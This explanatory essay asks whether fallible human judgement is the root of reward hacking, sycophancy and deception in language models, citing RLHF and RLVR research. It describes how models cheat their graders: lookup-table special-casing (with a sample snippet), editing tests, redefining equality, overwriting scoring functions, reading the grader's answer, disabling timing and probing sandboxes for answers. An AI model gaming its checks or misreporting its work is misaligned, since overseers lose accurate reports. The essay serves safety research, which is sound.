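# Reward hacking against automated tests and the claim that fallible human judgement is the root of AI misbehaviour

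## How AI models are scored in training and how they cheat the score

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it to continue a vast body of existing writing. Then they have it answer questions, score the answers, and adjust the model so that it gives high-scoring kinds of answers more often. This scoring seems to cause several kinds of misbehaviour. Models flatter the people they talk to, report success they have not had, and write programs that pass their tests without doing their job. A common explanation is that the people behind the scores cannot always tell good work from bad. How much this explains depends on where a score comes from and what exactly it rewards, because much of the scoring now runs without people and the cheating has continued.

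### Training by score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a number called the reward to represent success. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untrained thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random and the temperature swings widely. Over many attempts, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. Because only the reward guides this process, placing the thermometer beside a hot lamp would produce a thermostat that keeps the area near the lamp at 70°F and the rest of the room too cold.

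For a language model, the question corresponds to the room temperature and the whole answer to the switch. The model assigns a probability to each of a great many possible answers, and every reply is drawn according to those probabilities. In training, the developers' software draws several answers to one question, scores each, and then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine the probabilities. In Lambert's account, the shift for each answer combines the direction of change that would make that answer more likely with a number for how good the answer was. The answer becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

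A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gets that number by comparing answers to the same question with one another. In its simplest variant the number, known as the advantage, is the answer's own score minus the average score of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The original version also divides by the spread of the scores, and some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The formula does not depend on how an answer got its score.

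### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores go back to people's opinions of answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps: people give feedback on sample answers, developers fit a second model to that feedback, and the language model then trains against the second model. The second model is the reward model. Typically raters see two answers to one question and pick the better, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that

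$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either. If answer A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Lambert reports that for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the method, OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 questions and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000.

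People take part in RLHF by comparing answers. During the training run, the reward model gives the scores and nobody has to read what the language model writes, although developers often collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models, which kept the RLHF objective. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts: 7,473 and 7,500 from two collections of mathematics problems, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program could verify. For the mathematics problems, the program extracted the final answer and compared it with an answer key.

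In RLVR, people choose the problems, supply the answer key and write the checking program beforehand, but they never rate the model's answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say the method is appealing because the reward is cheap, it needs no human annotation, and developers widely assumed it would be hard to game.

In both RLHF and RLVR, a machine marks the answers. RLHF uses a reward model, which is trained to imitate human verdicts on answers and so picks up mistakes that raters make regularly. RLVR uses an answer-checking program, which applies a rule that people wrote instead of imitating their verdicts on answers.

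Computer code is usually scored with unit tests, each a few lines of code that run one piece of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A collection of these tests is a test suite, and the software around it is the grading harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the infrastructure that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. An agent here is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. Tests for agents often come from real software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers find a bug report and its published fix, give the agent the code from before the fix, and run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

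Many tasks have no answer key or obvious test. For these, developers may use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade answers or pick the better of two. According to Anthropic's comparison of graders, judges are flexible and can capture nuance, but their results vary and they need calibration against human graders. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. LLM judges can make odder mistakes. In work cited by Gupta and Joshi, they approved a response that consisted only of a colon.

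### When a high score is not good work

Each of these evaluators measures a proxy for what the developer wants. Raters' approval stands in for quality, and passing tests stands in for working software. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising for a proxy makes it stop tracking the real goal.

An evaluator can reject good work (a false negative), such as the answer "0.5" when the key has "1/2", or accept bad work (a false positive). Unit tests are prone to false positives because, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, passing them is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but a pass proves only that the program works on the inputs tested, which may be few. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a public collection of short programming tasks with about three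 tests each. An extended version has about 105 per task. Zhang also points out that these errors are not random. A wrong program that passes a small set of tests once will pass it every time, so it collects what Zhang calls "a standing reward".

Reward hacking is getting a high score by means that do not achieve what the score was meant to measure. Training reinforces this behaviour just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* observes. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model developer's technical report, describes agents exploiting the environment or the evaluation process, which suggests an active workaround. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely numerical definition, the pass rate on tests the agent can see minus the pass rate on hidden tests of the same requirements. Any positive gap counts, whether it comes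 from clumsy software whose parts fail to work together or from a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised its test inputs. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, but an honest mistake can be reward hacking under the numerical definition, while under the narrower one it is only a false positive.

The memorising compiler is an example of special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, lists a chain of "if" statements keyed to the exact test inputs as a telltale sign. Special-casing is easiest when the model can see the tests, as it sometimes can. One training prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) contains an example request for a small list-handling function, followed by three unit tests and a statement that those tests will decide whether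 the code counts as correct.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or quality. Lambert gives an example from April 2025, when a user told OpenAI's GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Deception is output that raises the model's score or serves some other end by leading someone to a false belief. One example is a report that every test passed when some had failed. Casper and colleagues argue that RLHF rewards misleading behaviour whenever raters mistakenly approve of it. Raters may approve of a wrong answer just because it sounds confident.

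### The median function

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The request shows the three tests:

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 |
| [5, 9, 7, 1] | 6 |
| [10, 20, 60, 30, 40] | 30 |

A proper solution sorts the list and finds the middle. A special-cased one is a lookup table with three entries:

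```
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if numbers == [5, 9, 7, 1]: return 6
    if numbers == [10, 20, 60, 30, 40]: return 30
```

This function passes all 3 tests but returns nothing for any other list. *TestJack* recommends probes like changing one number, which exposes the cheat here. The median of [3, 1, 4] is 3, but the table has no entry for that list. If the hidden tests use new lists, the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure is the largest possible, 100% minus 0%.

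The training software never runs that probe. It draws eight answers, the group size in Zhang's experiments, and gives 1 point to a function that passes all three tests and 0 to any other. Say the eight come out like this:

| Answer | How many | Tests passed | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Sorts, but takes the upper of two middle values | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.375 |
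| Takes the middle value without sorting | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Returns the mean | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 | −0.375 |

Three of the eight answers pass, so the group average is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failing answer has one of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training therefore reinforces the lookup table exactly as much as the correct function, while the function that sorts properly and fails only on lists of even length becomes less likely. One of the six wrong functions passes the suite, a false positive rate of one in six.

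Real training changes parameters that all the answers share, so the exact effect varies, but a simplified update shows the direction. It multiplies the share of each kind of answer by 1 + 0.4 × its advantage, where 0.4 is an arbitrary step size. The lookup table's share rises from 12.5% to 15.6%, the correct function's rises from 25% to 31.3%, and the failing functions' combined share falls from 62.5% to 53.1%. After ten such updates, with the average recalculated each time, about 98% of answers pass the tests, and about a third of all answers are lookup tables.

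More training of the same sort will not remove the lookup tables, because they earn the same score as the correct function. The ratio of correct functions to lookup tables therefore stays at about two to one, with some random variation from sampling. Once all eight answers in a group pass, every advantage is zero and the update stops. Judging by the scores, the developer would think the model has almost mastered computing medians.

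If the task in the example were so hard that the batch contained one lookup table and no correct functions, the average score would drop to 0.125 and the lookup table's advantage would rise to +0.875. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly when honest solutions are rarest. If no sample contained a lookup table, training could not reinforce that cheat, because the scoring acts only on answers the model already sometimes produces.

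Someone wrote three sound tests, and a program ran them and calculated the score. Nobody read the lookup table, so it could not have misled anyone. It is therefore unclear whether the fallibility of human judges can still be the root of the cheating.

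## The explanation from fallible human judgement

The claim that human judges are the root of the trouble took shape while RLHF was the main way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, and people's opinions stood behind most of the scores. According to this account, the human-evaluation explanation, sycophancy, reward hacking and deception all come from people's inability to evaluate AI output reliably. Laid out as an argument, it has four steps:

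1. Training rewards the outputs that human judges approve of.
2. Human judgement errs systematically, so certain kinds of bad work regularly win approval.
3. Optimisation makes those kinds of work more common.
4. The results are sycophancy, reward hacking and deception.

This argument draws on essays about how advanced AI might go wrong and on later experiments with language models. These sources differ in how much AI misbehaviour they attribute to human error.

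### From raters' errors to deception

The word "systematically" matters in step 2 because random errors average out. If raters pick the worse of two answers one time in ten, at random, a reward model trained on thousands of their comparisons will still score the better answers higher. But if the raters share a bias, the reward model will learn it, and more comparisons will make it learn the bias more exactly.

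In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best theory of how people will rate an answer has to include those errors. A system that learned this theory perfectly would give its highest marks to some work that only looks good. Yudkowsky is writing about AI far more capable than people, and concludes that perfectly maximising such ratings would kill the raters.

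Step 3 can work even without a shared bias. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about item 20, describes a selection effect that grows as people keep rating a model's new answers. Raters penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training comes to favour the kind they miss. One participant suggests having people rate a fixed set of descriptions instead, then concedes that the AI would game the reward model built from those ratings. The other argues that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, and that the damage comes from regions where the ratings are very wrong. The three tests for the median function fit this description, since they gave the right result for every answer except the lookup table.

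These steps readily explain sycophancy, since raters who like agreement will reward it. Deliberate deception takes more to explain. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company training a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback. Alex comes to understand that it is in training, who grades it and what they believe. Where the graders hold a false belief, agreeing with them scores better than honesty. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by lying about the solar system. Training would therefore favour a model that knowingly violates its makers' intent whenever doing so raises its score. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Complete honesty could at best score equally well, and only if training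 never included a case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher.

Cotra's version thus adds a premise about ability, because the model has to understand its judges. The lookup table required no such understanding.

### One cause, the main cause or a necessary one

Human error might be one cause of these misbehaviours among several, and an experiment in which raters' errors make a model more sycophantic supports this claim. It might be the main cause they share, but showing this would require evidence that it outweighs the other causes for all three misbehaviours. Or it might be necessary, so that none of them would occur without fallible human judges. A single clear case of reward hacking to which human misjudgement did not contribute would refute this last claim.

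None of the essays behind the explanation claims that fallible human judgement is necessary for AI misbehaviour. Yudkowsky lists item 20 alongside problems that perfect raters would not remove. In item 16, he argues that training a system on an exact target does not make it pursue that target in new circumstances. Natural selection, for example, optimised humans for passing on their genes, and they invented contraception. In item 19, he argues that nobody knows how to make a system care about things in the world instead of the signals it receives. For instance, no known test on a webcam's images guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe.

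Cotra comes close to reversing the necessity claim. Alex's training includes "other metrics of performance" besides human feedback. Alex is rewarded partly for writing programs that run efficiently and compile without bugs, and in games the evaluators may simply use the score. Cotra explains in a footnote why the essay still focuses on human feedback. Cotra expects developers to combine human and automated rewards, and observes that many researchers already consider fully automated rewards risky but are mostly optimistic about human feedback. The essay is meant to challenge that optimism, though Cotra agrees that adding human feedback is better than automating everything.

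An appendix to the essay also describes ways of getting reward without exploiting anyone's judgement of the work. Alex might edit the logs that evaluators see, or alter the rating software so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. Cotra considers these more speculative than exploiting people's biases.

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true, and reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that improve the measure. Some of Christiano's measures, such as reported life satisfaction, are human judgements, but others, such as company profits, are not anyone's rating of an AI's work.

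Human judgement enters Christiano's story later, when people notice that a measure has gone wrong and fix it. Christiano expects this to work until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to follow. This suggests another way to defend human error as the main shared cause, which is that bad measures, whatever their source, would persist because people fail to notice them. But this defence no longer uses step 1 of the argument, since training would not have to reward what judges approve of.

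Casper and colleagues divide the weaknesses of human judges into tractable and fundamental ones. A weakness is tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class mistakes from haste, inattention or seeing only part of the situation as tractable. The weaknesses they class as fundamental are that people evaluate difficult tasks badly, even with full information and plenty of time, and that people can be misled. As evidence of the first, they cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

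The same survey lists separate problems with reward models and with the training of the language model itself, so it does not trace everything to the raters. It also says RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written scoring rules, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not have specified in advance. Models already show sycophancy before RLHF, and the survey described it as unclear in 2023 how much RLHF contributed.

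### Do raters reward flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in human ratings. They first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Llama 2, the worst-affected model, fell by up to 27%. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so these tests could not show whether the feedback was responsible.

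The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons made by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of pairs that had not been used to fit it. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

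A further test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, a user stated the false belief, and the researchers compared a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user against a truthful one that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time when the truthful one corrected the user without explaining the mistake. When the truthful answer included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human crowdworkers also preferred the truthful explanation less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's false belief and could not look anything up, so they erred because the sycophantic answers convinced them, not out of vanity.

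So far this supports step 2, but the results for step 3 were mixed. Best-of-N sampling optimises without changing the model, by drawing N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. With the Claude 2 reward model and N up to 32, it reduced two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause, which is the weakest of the three claims.

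A follow-up from Meta makes even that look less general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from the public on pairs of competing models. Community Alignment gathers choices from annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

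| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters rewarded validation of bad moral claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly penalised it. One group of raters, under one set of instructions, can therefore make systematic errors that people in general do not.

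Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how sycophancy could arise even if raters make no errors. If most of the claims in a collection are valid, raters will rightly prefer agreement most of the time, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the claim is invalid. Step 2 would then be false, but sycophancy would still follow. They did not train a model on the data to test this.

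The team did train a model against LLM judges. They chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions from a prompt that never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still told the judge to reward avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on each set of instructions and, for comparison, on instructions favouring the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the chosen values and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the chosen value in all 20 pairs. Values picked at random gave effects in both directions.

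Three points is a small effect, and the choice of values made an effect more likely to be found. Still, no person rated any of the answers that the small model learned from, so something other than human ratings of its answers can make a model more sycophantic. It is harder to say whether the judge's instructions count as indirect human judgement.

### Wrong answers that convince

In the best-known experiment on deception, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of about 7 billion parameters and then asked people to check their work. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to check each answer. The other task was to write a program for a hard algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check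 each program and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer.

The reading task had two versions. In one, the reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers, and in the other from general Chatbot Arena votes. Training barely improved correctness on either task, but it made the judges approve more and err more:

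| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Judges' false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

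In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, as they were wrong more than half the time. They reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Nobody had asked for this behaviour or designed a reward to produce it, unlike in earlier experiments where researchers induced misleading behaviour on purpose.

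Only the reward model scored the model's answers in training, so the model could have found tricks that fooled the reward model but looked absurd to people. The tricks it found also fooled people, which is good evidence that the reward model had picked up weaknesses they share. The evaluators who gave the verdicts behind the first row had no time limit, so haste cannot fully explain that result, although the three-minute limit probably made the final judges easier to fool.

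The programming result is less straightforward. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their subjects checked code. The subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The trained model wrote programs that were less readable and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but were still wrong.

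The training in the programming experiment was RLVR with a weak test suite, although Wen and colleagues present it as RLHF and the two tests did stand in for human judges. A developer who had picked the same two tests to save money would have produced the same model. The programming result therefore shows that code optimised against a weak check can fool people as well as the check. The reading results are better evidence that people's weaknesses created the pressure to cheat, which the programming result does not show.

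### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can also reward bad work without reasoning badly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved this for a simplified model of RLHF. In their model, $s$ is everything that happened and $G(s)$ is how good it really was. The judge sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about what might have produced it. The apparent value of $s$ is the average true value of those possibilities, weighted by the belief:

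$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

The judge then compares cases using the same formula as in ordinary RLHF, but with apparent values in place of true ones. With unlimited comparisons, training recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and optimises it.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and the judge believes that 80% of error-free logs come from successful installations. The judge would then value an error-free log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Suppose also that the agent can prove its success with a long log, but that the extra length reduces the value by 0.2.

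| What happened | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | −1 | −1 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds with a short, clean log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds with a long log | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the installation is going to fail, hiding the error raises the apparent value by 1.6, and the judge will prefer the hidden failure about 83% of the time. If the installation is going to succeed, the long log looks better than the short one although it is worse. Lang and colleagues call hiding the error deceptive inflation and producing the long log overjustification, which means giving up some real value to make a good impression.

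They prove that when RLHF of this kind fails to produce the best behaviour, it produces at least one of the two. The core of the reasoning is that, for any way of behaving, average apparent value minus average true value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. When training fails, it selects a behaviour that looks at least as good as the best one but is worse. The difference between apparent and true value is therefore larger for the selected behaviour than for the best one, so the judge overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both.

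The judge in this proof reasons more consistently than real people do. The gap would close if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and calculated perfectly, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. The failure comes mostly from a lack of information, and the derivation does not require the judge to be a person. Casper and colleagues describe a physical example in their survey. People watched flat images of a robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen.

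### What the explanation predicts

If human misjudgement is the main source of these failures, they should be the kind that people tend to miss. The invented evidence in the reading experiment fits this explanation, because the reader had little time to check it. Code that avoids the mistakes people usually look for fits too. A crude lookup table does not, because anyone who opened the file would see the cheat at once.

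If fallible human judgement is the cause, the failures should also be worst on the tasks that people judge least accurately. The results from Sharma and colleagues seem to support this, since both the crowdworkers and the reward model did worse on the harder misconceptions. However, Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, so the hard cases were hard for the model by definition, and its lack of knowledge may explain some of the pattern. A cleaner test would vary how well people can judge a task while keeping the model's knowledge of it fixed.

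Finally, better help for judges should reduce the failures, and the same study gives some idea of how much. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and let an evaluator pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal evaluator that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%. Changing only the evaluator made a large difference, but no assistance can be relied on to bring human raters close to that ideal.

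Cotra doubts that help of this kind would be enough for a very capable model. If better-informed people graded Alex's honesty towards less-informed ones, as if twelfth-graders were grading what it told ninth-graders, Alex would stop telling the less-informed people what they want to hear. But the developers will eventually run out of better-informed people, and Alex could behave as if the best available judges were always watching and exploit whatever those judges get wrong. On this view, better judges make deception rarer but also harder to spot. Cotra would expect it to disappear only if people could keep up with everything the model learns or read its intentions directly.

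The necessity claim makes a blunter prediction, which is that the failures should stop once no human judgement goes into the score.

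## What coding agents do to the tests that grade them

Coding agents are a good way to check that prediction, because a program usually grades their work and nobody has to read it. They still cheat, whether by writing code that works only on the tested inputs, altering the tests or the scoring software, or looking for a copy of the answer.

### Tests that cover too little

Zhao and colleagues caught an agent building a lookup table like the one in the hypothetical median example, but on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check features one at a time, but not the tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

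Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap was never zero.

In the most blatant case, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a machine can run. It instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs, and returned the stored output whenever it recognised an input. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that managed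 the agent's attempts chose the fake compiler over the real one because it selected by visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate cheating, so their average gap mostly measures unfinished software.

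They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision, with the goal of compiling a well-known suite of over 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from faulty programs that it accepted but should have rejected. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected faulty ones.

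Adding tests to narrow the gap had mixed results. Showing the agent tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet more demands at once.

### Permission to change the tests

It is often hard to tell a cheat from a clumsy solution, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made honest success impossible. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told agents to put the instructions first, so any pass meant the agent had violated them. In one version of each problem, they changed a single expected result. In another, they kept the original test and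 added a contradictory copy, so no consistent function could pass both.

The agents could read and edit the tests, though their instructions forbade editing them. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback. On problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short contest problems with one changed result, it passed 2.9%.

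The agents passed the tests by editing them, special-casing them, redefining equality so that any comparison came out true, or counting how often the test suite had called a function and changing the answer accordingly. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents did worse on the original, solvable problems.

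METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes similar behaviour on tasks that agents could solve honestly. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating. On one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running grading program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the routine seemed to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the function that scored its work with one that always reported success.

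METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea of cheating. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the software around the model differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code.

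METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks, which could have widened the gap. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks and found far more cases. On HCAST, they read only the runs that a language model had flagged, and they call that monitor crude.

Researchers disagree about how well a language model can detect cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) removes the need for a language model judge by planting known loopholes in tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one.

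METR also asked o3 about its own conduct. After it had planned to take the grader's answer, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating did fit. METR then took one task on which o3 usually cheated, added various instructions, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results, which count the runs where o3's first response contained a plan to cheat:

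| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to the kind of solution the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the code would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, each instruction changed the count by at most three runs, which could easily be chance. METR describes the effect of the plain instructions as nearly negligible.

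Instructions had a much larger effect in ImpossibleBench. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. That wording included an instruction to stop and explain the problem if the agent found a faulty test, which gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without passing. METR's instructions did not include this option, which may explain part of the difference. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, similar strict wording only reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%.

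METR knows of only one case of a person cheating like this on its tasks, even though it pays people more for better scores. However, people had simpler ways to cheat that the models lacked, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### Access to the answer

Many coding tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so a correct answer exists. *Coding or Cheating?* measures how hard agents look for it. The study ran nine models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Its author had cut off the network, removed every later version from the project's history and made the files read-only, so the agents could not find the existing fixes.

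Nearly every model searched anyway. In the mildest attempts, models looked for later versions of the project in its ordinary history. In more serious ones, they searched the version-control system's internal storage for records that the history no longer linked to, and in the most serious, they searched the rest of the disk or probed the limits of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agent ran. Models usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. None searched on two easy tasks, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark built from an old copy of the project, and that the fix might still be in storage. It tried the history, the network and the disk before working on the problem itself.

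The study gives no overall rate, and its categories are broad. The most serious one includes listing installed packages, which programmers do for ordinary reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 was almost clean. Its only recorded search was for installed packages, a sensible step in a task about a broken build. The author concludes that Anthropic has resolved the cheating reported in earlier Claude models.

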